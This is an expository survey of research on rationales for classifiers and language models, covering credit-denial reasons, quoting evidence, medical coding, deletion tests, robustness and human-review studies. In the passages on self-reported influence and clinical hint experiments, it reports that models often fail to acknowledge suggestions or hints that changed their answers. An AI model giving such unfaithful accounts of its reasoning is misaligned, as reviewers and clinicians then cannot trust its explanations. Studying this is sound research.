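Their main example concerns credit decisions, which use tables of data instead of text. US law requires lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant the principal reasons. This requirement is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Their method divides the difference between the two scores among the applicant's factors, such as credit history, and names the factors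 with the largest shares.

The result depends on the reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues favour one close to the approval threshold, because applicants need to know where they fell short of approval rather than how they differ from an ideal customer. The Wells Fargo method allows such a profile, but the researchers illustrated it with one at a favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

Factors that interact are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. The method splits the 4 points equally, so the two interacting factors get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would remove all 4 points, more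 than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem, but it could omit factors that led to a penalty. If either of two factors is enough to trigger the penalty and the applicant has both, changing only one makes no difference, so the notice would list neither. US rules require the stated reasons to be accurate but do not specify how to divide a joint effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Wells Fargo ranking would have to justify giving more weight to a factor's share of the score than to what the applicant could gain by correcting it.

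## Rationales from large language models

A large language model can classify a text and quote support for the label in the same answer. It needs only an instruction to choose a label from a list and copy out the words that support it, without a selector or human rationales. For the ten-token film review, it would probably answer "negative" and quote "dull mess". But it generates the quotation one token at a time, like any other text, so this process doesn't guarantee that the quoted words are in the review or that they influenced the label.

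### Label first or quotation first

Sun distinguishes systems that predict and then explain, systems that explain and then predict, and systems that do both together. If x is the text, y the label and z the quotation, the two possible orders split the probability of an answer differently:

label first: p(y | x) × p(z | x, y)

quotation first: p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

If the model gives the label first, the quotation can't have influenced it, just as AT-BMC's highlights can't influence its labels. The model may still have relied on the quoted passage. When the quotation comes first, the label can depend on it, but also on the rest of the text, because x still appears in the last term. In a select-then-predict model, that term would be p(y | z). We could impose the same limit by sending the quotation back in a separate request without the rest of the text, although the choice of quotation could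 still reveal a label.

Asking for the label and the rationale in one output doesn't avoid the problem, because one still has to come first. Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering, so even a label at the start of the answer may follow a long discussion of the evidence.

Whether a model gives its label before or after its evidence can affect accuracy too. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, both since superseded, on five datasets. Requiring evidence raised GPT-4's accuracy by 7.9 points on Evidence Inference and 5.0 points on HealthFC, a health fact-checking dataset, but made little difference on the other three. Where the order mattered for GPT-4, putting the label first was usually better. Gemini showed no significant difference.

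Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested whether a label and an explanation generated together are connected. Their T5-based models produced a label followed by a free-text explanation. In one test, the researchers added random noise to the input. On a set of commonsense questions, the labels and explanations both held up under low noise and got much worse at about the same noise level. In the other test, they hid the input words that most influenced the label and retrained the model. This damaged the explanations more than hiding random words did, and hiding the words that mattered for the explanation also damaged the labels.

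Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test is also fairly easy to pass, since enough noise will ruin any network's output. The other test would be more useful for quotations, because it could show whether the words that influence the label also influence what the model quotes.

Explanations were also less informative when the model that wrote them did not produce labels. A separate model given only these explanations answered 53.5% of the commonsense questions correctly, compared with 62.0% when the explanations came from a model that also produced labels. A model that explains first may therefore still have to work out the label before it can explain it.

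### Invented and reworded quotations

A language model can generate any token in its vocabulary, including words that don't occur in the text it is classifying. It may correct a spelling, expand an abbreviation or supply a plausible sentence from its training data. In *FiD-Ex*, Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2020) worried that earlier models of this kind could invent evidence even for wrong answers.

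FiD-Ex trains the model to identify evidence sentences by marker instead of writing them out. It puts a marker before each sentence of the input (S1, S2 and so on), and the model outputs a label followed by markers, as in "False explanation: S2 explanation: S3". A program then replaces each marker with the original sentence. The table compares this with a model that writes out the sentences itself. Both versions read the same shortened documents, and all scores are out of 100.

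| Dataset | Accuracy, written out | Accuracy, markers | Token F1, written out | Token F1, markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 65.4 | 72.9 | 46.9 | 50.3 |
| Movie Reviews | 89.5 | 89.0 | 30.0 | 57.7 |
| Evidence Inference | 64.2 | 63.3 | 14.8 | 29.4 |
| MultiRC | 78.3 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 72.3 |

Markers improved the match with human rationales on all four datasets. They made little difference to accuracy except on BoolQ. Letting the model read more of each clinical trial article, in ten separately encoded parts, raised token F1 on Evidence Inference further, to 49.8. Markers guarantee that the evidence is quoted exactly, but the model can still point to the wrong sentence.

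Whole sentences are too long for some purposes. A medical coder, for example, may need only two words. For short quotations, a program can instead search the source for an exact match. The model can still invent text, but the program can reject an invented quotation or ask for another. The search must match whole words, or it will accept "emia" from "anemia". It also needs the quotation's position, because "pneumonia" would match even in "no evidence of pneumonia".

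### Training a medical coder to quote

Span-Centric Learning, the method that Zhang and colleagues tested against the human marks in MDACE, trains a language model to quote a phrase before assigning a code. Few hospital notes have marked evidence, so most of the training uses short phrases paired with codes, such as "right wrist sprain" and S63.501A. The researchers collected the phrases in three steps:

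1. They took discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, along with the codes already assigned to them. For each code, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters looked for a supporting phrase, with the option of answering that there was none.
2. They kept up to ten of the most frequent phrases for each code and added terms and descriptions from the official coding manuals.
3. For codes with too few phrases, the Llama model adapted phrases from related codes, for example by changing the side of the body. An automatic check rejected phrases that sounded unnatural or didn't support the code, and the model tried again with the reasons for rejection.

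In the first step, the Llama model found a supporting phrase for 78.2% of about 1.77 million code assignments and no evidence for 20.6%. The remaining outputs were unreadable. The 20.6% refers to codes that hospitals had already assigned, so it is not the finished model's error rate. The hospitals' coders had worked from the full patient record, but MIMIC-IV contains only the discharge summaries, so the evidence for many codes is in documents that outsiders cannot read. The Llama model may also have missed some evidence. Without the option of answering "none", it would have had to supply a phrase for every code, and the coding model would have learned false connections.

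An 8-billion-parameter model then learned to predict codes from about 200,000 phrases. After that, it learned to write each phrase before its code, using 248 full documents with marked evidence. To keep it from forgetting the rarer codes, every training batch combined one document with 15 phrases. Without those phrases, micro-F1 fell from 57.2 to 43.8.

The table compares three ways of training the same model. ACI is a set of outpatient visits.

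| Training | Full documents | Micro-F1, MDACE | Micro-F1, ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | About 120,000 | 47.0 | 47.9 |
| Codes and automatically extracted evidence | About 120,000 | 55.7 | 53.6 |
| Span-Centric Learning | 248 | 57.2 | 67.3 |

The best competing system on MDACE scored 54.8, and the best on ACI scored 62.0 using GPT-5, a 2025 model. Zhang and colleagues trained their model only once, so its small advantages on MDACE are less certain than its larger ones on ACI.

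On MDACE, 98.9% of the model's quotations appeared word for word in the notes. Most of the others had slight alterations, such as "Astha" for "Asthma" and "ventricular fibrillation" for "vfib". Quotations can expose gaps in the benchmark. For a patient who hit her arm on a pole during a tennis match, the model added a code for racquet sports and quoted "playing tennis". That code counted as an error under the benchmark, but the quotation shows why it might be correct.

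An exact quotation is traceable, meaning a reader can find it in the source, but it may not be faithful to how the model chose the label. A model could assign the asthma code because the text mentions an inhaler and still quote "asthma". A misspelled quotation such as "Astha" fails the exact match even if the model relied on the word "Asthma".

Zhang and colleagues compared the quotations with the notes, which measures traceability, and with human marks, which measures plausibility. In the table, adding evidence to the same 120,000 training documents raised coding micro-F1 on MDACE by 8.7 points. But a model can learn better from evidence without basing each code on the phrase it quotes. To test whether it does, we would have to delete the phrase and every equivalent mention, then check whether the code disappears.

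### Whether models can report what influenced them

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 11 leading models. They asked general knowledge questions and added an answer suggested by the user. Each model had to end its response by naming any information its answer relied on. The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer originally but at most once in the four repeats.

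Nine of the 11 models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% of cases, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that made no difference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of case, was therefore (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66. This was the highest score of any model, and guessing would score 0.50.

Training can improve how accurately models report what influenced them. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on their own responses, after correcting the final statement to match the results of the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. A model trained instead to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning did so there, but still scored 0.50 in its final answer. With the first method, models trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of other sources,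 such as retrieved passages.

Whole pieces of information, such as documents, should be easier for a model to report than individual words. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could identify which of several documents would change its answer most if removed. The model was right for 26% of 200 questions, about the rate expected from guessing among four documents. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) found that models asked for their most important words often name words from the instructions, such as the descriptions of the labels.

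### Asking for words or calculating them

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can calculate the important words from gradients or attention instead of asking the model for them. Studies comparing the two approaches differ on which is more faithful.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, favour asking the model for its rationale. An updated version of their study covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models first classified a text and, if they were right, picked out the words that supported the label. Their agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film-review sentences. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 for news articles about forced labour, and from 0.12 to 0.24 for claims about climate change.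 People also found the climate claims hard, and their agreement with one another averaged only 0.36.

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked words in the film reviews and news articles and measured how far the models' preference for the correct label fell. The first words masked had more effect when they came from the models' own rationales than when they were the top words from two gradient-based methods. Those methods often gave their highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker for the start of the text.

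However, the comparison favoured the models' rationales. A list of quoted words has no ranking, so the researchers ranked the words by how much masking each one lowered the score. For the gradient-based methods, they used the rankings those methods produced. Masking the quoted words in random order had a weaker effect, so part of the apparent advantage came from the ranking.

Fayyaz and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with older models. They used e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, which contains about 100 short biographies to be classified by medical occupation. They gave each rationale the same number of words as the human one and included texts that the models had misclassified.

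Of the five models, GPT-4 Turbo chose words that best matched the ones people chose. When asked to pick out the words supporting its label, it had an F1 of 52.5 on e-SNLI, 43.2 on FEVER and 60.8 on MedicalBios, compared with 26.5, 33.9 and 22.0 for random words. Faithfulness was tested only on the three open models, by masking the chosen words and counting how often the label changed. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed after the models were fine-tuned on each task. The gradient method multiplies each word's gradient by its input vector.

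| Dataset and model | Words the model named | Gradient method | Random words | Human rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral | 16.3 | 41.3 | 27.0 | 50.0 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 2 | 33.0 | 46.0 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 3 | 22.3 | 46.0 | 28.3 | 51.0 |
| FEVER, Mistral | 7.3 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 18.7 |
| FEVER, Llama 2 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| FEVER, Llama 3 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 8.7 | 18.0 |
| MedicalBios, Mistral | 8.8 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 14.2 |
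| MedicalBios, Llama 2 | 14.2 | 16.8 | 5.3 | 20.4 |
| MedicalBios, Llama 3 | 16.1 | 18.8 | 0.9 | 22.3 |

The gradient method did better in all nine comparisons, but the differences were large only on e-SNLI. For Llama 3 on MedicalBios, the gap was about three biographies. On e-SNLI, masking the words that Mistral and Llama 3 named had less effect than masking random words. This may be partly because the models sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to mask.

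Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the models because the test had failed on the original Mistral and Llama 2, which were so biased towards certain labels that masking every word in e-SNLI or FEVER changed fewer than 2% of their answers. On MedicalBios, where the original models were already accurate, the gradient method did better for Mistral and Llama 2. But for Llama 3, masking the words that the model named changed 36.9% of labels, compared with 28.8% for the gradient method.

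Fine-tuning may therefore explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. It trains a model to classify but not to explain, so the reasons the model gives may no longer match how it classifies. On e-SNLI, fine-tuning lowered the agreement between the words Llama 3 named and human rationales from 43.1 to 30.0, while agreement for the gradient method rose from 44.6 to 49.2. These faithfulness tests used only small models. Users of most leading commercial models have no access to gradients and can only ask for reasons or change the input.

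### Removing the stated reasons

Two clinical studies from 2026 changed the input in this way, using multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions. The models answered and explained their reasoning step by step. The researchers then asked the questions again, each time blanking out the information behind one of the steps. Only about 10% of these changes altered the answer.

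Removing steps harmed more answers than it improved, and overall accuracy fell by one to five points. The paper concludes the opposite because it compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, even though about 90% of the answers were right to begin with.

Another of their experiments, which gives clearer evidence, added a hint that pointed to a wrong option. ChatGPT then chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Without hints, the models had been wrong on only 8% to 14% of the questions, so the hint must have caused most of the wrong answers that matched it, and a faithful rationale would have to mention it. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

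In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 questions. They then removed each concept from the question and asked again. On average, removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. In one question about a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, GPT-4o mini kept its answer when they removed the facial features but changed it when they removed the heart defect.

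Some of those changes were probably random. The researchers also asked each question ten times without removing anything, and the models didn't always give the same answer:

| Model | Answer changed after removal | Repeated runs with a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 33% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 8% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 4% |
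| MiniMax | 13% | 9% |

If both tests used the same settings, OpenBioLLM's answers changed about as often by chance as they did after a removal. Random variation may also help explain why removals changed the answer more often when the model was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%), since models tend to answer difficult questions less consistently. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the related objection that deleting even a comma can change a model's output. Removing irrelevant text of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the concept itself.

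The low percentages show that a clinician can't assume the answer depends on each reason given. They don't prove that most of the stated reasons were invented, because redundant evidence can hide the effect of a reason the model did use, as in other deletion tests.

### Searching for a small set of evidence

We can search for a small part of the input that reproduces a model's prediction, instead of asking the model for its reasons. *Tree-of-Evidence* (Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues, 2026) does this for a clinical model that predicts outcomes such as death in hospital. The model has 109 million parameters and is not a generative language model, but the method addresses the same problem. Each unit of evidence is either one hour of vital signs and laboratory results or about three sentences from a radiology report.

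The search starts with no evidence and tries adding each unit in turn. It keeps the eight best sets, tries adding another unit to each of them, and continues until a set reproduces the prediction well enough or contains ten units. The score for a set m is:

score(m) = C(m) + λS(m) − μK(m)

C is the probability that the model gives its original class when it receives only that set. S is 1 minus the difference between the new probability and the original one, and K is the number of units. The researchers set λ to 1 and μ to 0.05.

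Suppose the full record gives a 0.86 probability of death. A set of two units that gives 0.80 scores 0.80 + 0.94 − 0.10 = 1.64, and one that gives 0.86 scores 0.86 + 1 − 0.10 = 1.76. A set that gives 0.97 also scores 1.76, because the gain in C cancels the loss in S. The score therefore doesn't favor evidence that exaggerates the risk. Removing S doubled the average difference from the original probability, from 0.040 to 0.080.

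With five units, the model predicted death in hospital almost as well as with the full record. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, was 0.800 compared with 0.806. The advantage over other methods was greatest with very little evidence. With one unit, predictions differed from the original probability by an average of 0.096, compared with 0.123 for SHAP, which scores each unit's importance. With five units, the two methods were almost equal, and with ten, SHAP was more accurate. The model also always received X-ray and heart-tracing results, which didn't count towards the limit.

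The selected text contributed little to these predictions. With radiology reports as the only searchable evidence, the area under the curve was 0.559, barely better than chance. For one high-risk patient, the search chose eight hours of measurements and then a report that described fluid in the lungs. Nnamdi and colleagues present the report as useful clinical context, and a clinician would probably find it the most convincing part of the evidence, but adding it slightly lowered the match with the original prediction, from 0.840 to 0.833.

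Applying the same search to a large language model would take a lot of computation. With 44 units, a full search can test almost 2,900 combinations. The clinical model can do this in about 13 milliseconds because it stores its encoding of each passage and repeats only the small final calculations. A language model that processes all the passages together would generally need a new run for each combination.

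## Whether rationales make classifiers more robust and reviewers more accurate

Rationales can be useful even if they only partly explain a prediction. Researchers have tested two possible benefits and found them less reliable than the arguments for them suggest. A classifier that bases its labels on the relevant passages might be harder to mislead with irrelevant ones, and a person checking those labels might catch more errors with the supporting text in view.

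### Distracting sentences

Suppose someone adds "The popcorn was delicious" to the negative film review. A classifier that reads the whole text may treat "delicious" as praise for the film. In a select-then-predict model, the predictor's label can't change as long as the selector still picks only "dull mess", but the selector also reads the new sentence and may pick "delicious".

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) compares a BERT classifier that reads the full text with two select-then-predict models that also use BERT. VIB learns its selections by random sampling, while SPECTRA calculates them without randomness. The researchers trained the models on unaltered text, then added one sentence to the start or end of each test input.

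Adding random words or random Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only one or two points. Sentences written to resemble the task lowered them much more. The sentence added for the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married" was "Jason Bourne was unmarried", and one added to positive beer reviews was "The tea looks horrible". The table gives accuracy before and after adding these sentences, or F1 for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

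| Dataset | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

The select-then-predict models lost fewer points than the full-text model on four of the five datasets, but this did not always leave them with higher scores. On MultiRC, all three models had almost the same accuracy, and on SQuAD the full-text model still scored highest. The clearest benefit was on beer reviews, where both select-then-predict models stayed near 90% while the full-text model fell below the 68.9% that always choosing the more common label would have achieved.

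On hotel reviews, the protection failed because VIB's selector had learned to pick words that matter for cleanliness regardless of what they described. When the added sentence called a car "dirty" or "clean", the selector picked that adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for "old" or "new".

Training VIB's selector on human rationales increased the loss caused by a distracting sentence from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER and from 20.6 to 30.0 on SQuAD. But the supervised version started from a higher score, and the two were about equally accurate once the distracting sentence was present. When that sentence was placed at the start on FEVER, the supervised selector picked it in 88% of cases and the unsupervised one in 56%, probably because human rationales in FEVER usually share words with the claim, as the added sentences did.

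Chen and colleagues then inserted random Wikipedia sentences during training and taught the selector to skip them. With this training, the supervised model lost 3.9 points on FEVER instead of 8.8, even though the inserted sentences had nothing to do with the claims. On MultiRC, the loss barely changed, from 5.0 to 4.6 points.

### Text from a new source

A classifier may also have to label text from a source it was not trained on, where different words are useful. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained models on one set of reviews and tested them on two others without retraining. They used three general review collections and three categories of Amazon product reviews, which gave 12 combinations of training and test sets.

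The differentiable-mask model of Bastings and colleagues did not differ significantly from a full-text model in nine of the 12 tests. FRESH, which trains a new classifier on selected text, did not differ significantly from the full-text model in five, and only when it used one of the two best methods for scoring words. Each model had only five training runs, so these tests could easily have missed real differences.

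The results suggest that a classifier often loses little accuracy on a new source when it selects text, but not that selecting text makes it more robust. The differentiable-mask model had a higher average score than the full-text model in only three of the 12 combinations. When trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB film reviews, it had a macro-F1 of 73.3, compared with 84.5 for the full-text model.

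One reason is that a selector applies the selection patterns it learned in training to new datasets. On SST's film-review sentences, a selector trained on the same dataset kept 56.8% of the words, while one trained on Yelp's longer reviews kept 14.1%. Classifiers trained on different sources also rely on different vocabulary. In a grocery review that began "Delicious and at a good price", the classifier trained on grocery reviews relied most on "delicious", while those trained on reviews of music products relied on more general words such as "good".

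Chrysostomou and Aletras also found that faithfulness scores can rise on unfamiliar text even when the highlights are no more faithful. For a classifier trained on Yelp, the normalized comprehensiveness of one scoring method was 0.16 on Yelp and 0.23 on IMDB. The score for random highlights rose by the same amount, from 0.12 to 0.19, so the classifier was apparently more sensitive on IMDB to the removal of any words. They recommend always reporting the score for random highlights alongside the others.

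### Penalising the wrong highlights

We can also leave the full text available and train the classifier to rely on the words people would mark. This approach, known as explanation regularization, calculates an importance score r̂ₜ for each token from the classifier's own gradients or attention, and penalises the difference from the human rationale rₜ, which is 1 for marked tokens and 0 for the rest. One version of the loss is:

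L = L_task + λ (1/n) Σ |r̂ₜ − rₜ|

Suppose a person marks "dull mess" in the ten-token review and the classifier's scores are 0.6 for "dull", 0.4 for "mess", 0.3 for "start" and 0 for everything else. The average difference is (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 10 = 0.13. Training can reduce it by making the classifier rely more on "dull mess" or less on "start".

*ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) trained classifiers on SST with 18 combinations of scoring method and penalty, then tested them on other kinds of reviews. The table gives accuracy, averaged over three runs, for training on labels alone and for three of the combinations.

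| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Gradient scores, absolute difference | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Attention scores, absolute difference | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| UNIREX highlighter, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 |

No combination significantly improved accuracy on SST. Several improved it on the unfamiliar datasets, while others made it much worse. The gain on long film reviews, from 89.8% to 95.5%, amounts to only about 11 of 200 reviews. The classifiers trained only on labels also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points compared with 1.3 for the gradient version, so one poor run may account for part of the gap.

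The gains also didn't depend on people marking each review. When Joshi and colleagues replaced the human rationales with words marked using general lists of emotional words, the gradient version still reached 92.0% accuracy on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on long film reviews. The penalty may therefore have helped mainly by directing the classifier towards words that express an opinion in any kind of review. More annotation didn't consistently improve accuracy. With the same method of choosing which reviews to annotate, accuracy on long film reviews was 96.5% when 5% of the training data had rationales and 93.5% when half of it did.

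### When human rationales improve accuracy

Accuracy on familiar text is harder to improve, as ExPred's mixed results also suggest. To find out why, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, tested how useful the rationales were to a trained classifier. An ordinary BERT classifier was right on 68% of MultiRC questions with the full passage and 74% with only the human rationale, so a model that selected rationales well could improve accuracy.

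They then removed marked words from the rationales, which kept their advantage over the full passage until about 40% of those words were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Token F1 penalizes missing and extra words alike, so a selector trained to match human marks as closely as possible may not give the best accuracy.

About a quarter of the MultiRC rationales led the classifier to the wrong answer. Given the full passage, it would have answered 27% of those questions correctly.

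Carton and colleagues used these findings to change the training. They penalised missed words more heavily, selected whole sentences, and tagged words as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones. They also tried ignoring rationales that led to wrong predictions, but this either had no effect or did harm.

| Accuracy | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with full text | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
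| Standard training on human rationales | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Best version | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

The gains on MultiRC and FEVER were statistically significant, but the gain on e-SNLI was not. These are the best results from dozens of versions, so the gains look somewhat larger than a developer should expect. All three best versions used tags, which let their predictors read the whole text, so they gained accuracy by giving up the guarantee that the label depends only on the highlight.

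Sufficiency, which measures how well a rationale alone reproduces a prediction, might help identify in advance which rationales are worth training on. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, from November 2025, tested this with four small language models on 14 versions of six datasets. An added training loss pushed each model's last-layer attention towards the human rationale.

Average scores improved in about half of the 56 combinations of model and task, but the improvement was consistent across training runs in only ten, five of which involved BERT. The largest gain reported for BERT was a 14% rise in F1 for recognising arguments on topics absent from the training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The paper also cites Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2025), who found that training with rationales did not necessarily help on text from new domains.

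Even for BERT, good sufficiency was only moderately correlated with improvement, and with six datasets that correlation could easily be due to chance. Among individual texts, those with the worst sufficiency tended to receive the most accurate predictions. This is partly because the study measured sufficiency by how far the correct label's probability fell, and that drop can be large only if the classifier was fairly confident of the label to begin with.

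For hate speech, rationales containing every word that any annotator had marked mostly helped more than those containing only the words all annotators had marked. This agrees with the damage tests on MultiRC. Broader highlights therefore seem safer for training.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

A highlight that helps a classifier does not necessarily help the person checking it. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. A linear classifier was right 87% of the time, while people do no better than chance. Each condition had 80 participants recruited online, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

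The highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier, with darker shading for larger weights. They did not show which label each word supported.

| What participants received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Classifier's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and highlights | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

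Highlights without a label helped only slightly. Some of that improvement may have come from the practice examples, since one participant noticed that an invented review among them used "my" and "I" many times.

Adding highlights to the label raised participants' accuracy by more than ten points. They could have improved without getting better at judging the reviews, because the labels were 87% accurate and accepting more of them tended to raise accuracy. Participants accepted 78.7% of labels with real highlights and 73.4% of labels with highlights on random words. Even the random highlights significantly increased acceptance compared with the label alone.

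These figures also allow an estimate of how often people accepted wrong labels. If a is the share of correct labels they accepted and w the share of wrong ones, then:

labels accepted: 0.87a + 0.13w = 0.787

correct answers: 0.87a + 0.13(1 − w) = 0.725

Participants who saw real highlights accepted an estimated 79% of correct labels and 74% of wrong ones, and Lai and Tan found no statistically significant difference between the two. The highlights made participants more likely to accept the classifier's labels but did little to help them notice its mistakes.

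### Judging toxic comments

A fairer test needs a classifier that people can improve on. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) deliberately chose Wikipedia comments on which their classifier often failed. They first asked 108 people whether the comments were toxic. For 48 comments each, another 480 participants, 80 in each of six conditions, then guessed which of four ranges contained the share of people who had called the comment toxic.

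The classifier was a select-then-predict model trained with an extra objective that encouraged it to highlight all the toxic text. It chose the right range for only 37.5% of the comments. The table shows the share of participants' guesses that were right, too low or too high, and the share that matched the classifier's choice.

| What participants received | Right | Too low | Too high | Matched classifier | Seconds per comment |
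|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Label | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Label and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 53.3% | 10.0 |

Showing people the label made them agree with the classifier more often, whether it was right or wrong. Highlights did not significantly change their accuracy or their overall agreement with the classifier. Two other kinds of highlight, one limited to the most toxic passage and one that marked individual toxic words, made no significant difference either. The study was large enough to detect a change of about five points in accuracy, so it could have missed smaller effects.

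Highlights did change the kind of mistake people made. When people saw no predicted label, the share of guesses that were too low rose from 27.6% to 35.3% with highlights. Carton and colleagues suggest that people focused on the marked words and paid less attention to the rest, which sometimes contained toxic language. When labels were shown, highlights made people more sceptical of "toxic" predictions but more willing to accept "nontoxic" ones, which usually came with little or no highlighting. A lack of highlighting can therefore reassure reviewers about comments in which the classifier has missed toxic language.

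The only clear benefit of the highlights was speed. Participants took longer when they had the classifier's label to consider, and adding highlights removed that delay. A moderation team might value the saved time, but not if more abusive comments get through.

### Why a convincing highlight can hide an error

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested people working with an AI about as accurate as they were, on three datasets of sentiment and reasoning questions. People working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not increase that gain, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

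Highlights can lead a reviewer to accept more labels without making the reviewer more accurate. In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 100 texts and gets 80 right. Without highlights, a reviewer accepts 72 of the correct labels and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, making 80 correct decisions. With highlights, the reviewer accepts 76 of the correct labels but rejects only 4 of the wrong ones. That is still 80 correct decisions, but the reviewer now accepts 16 wrong labels instead of 12.

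A highlight helps a reviewer find errors only if it tends to look less convincing when the label is wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 labels right, and gives convincing highlights for 90% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones. Then 72 correct labels and 16 wrong ones have convincing highlights, so a label with a convincing highlight is right 72 / 88 ≈ 82% of the time. The reviewer learns almost nothing from the highlight, since 80% of all the labels were right. If only 20% of the wrong labels had convincing highlights, a label with one would be right 72 / 76 ≈ 95% of the time.

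Training on human rationales can make a classifier's errors harder for a reviewer to catch, because a model like AT-BMC can also highlight convincing text for a wrong label. An absurd highlight, such as the words "Posting" and "Host" in LIME's example, is a more useful warning. CAML's physician study didn't test whether highlights help coders catch wrong codes.

Whether highlights help reviewers also depends on the task. If a classifier assigns the code for pneumonia and highlights "no evidence of pneumonia", a reader can reject the code immediately. Highlighting "my" in a hotel review doesn't let the reader check the label in this way. Highlights are therefore most likely to help when the marked passage is enough to judge the label and would take time to find in a long document. The reviewer also needs knowledge that the classifier lacks, or they will find few errors to correct. Lai and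 Tan propose teaching people what the highlighted features mean before asking people to use them.

A written explanation may be more useful than a highlight when the meaning of a passage is in dispute. In *BiasX* (2023), a study with over 450 participants, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave moderators short statements of the social bias that a comment implied. Performance on toxic comments that were hard to recognise improved by 7.2% with expert-written explanations, but by only 2.4% with imperfect machine-written ones.
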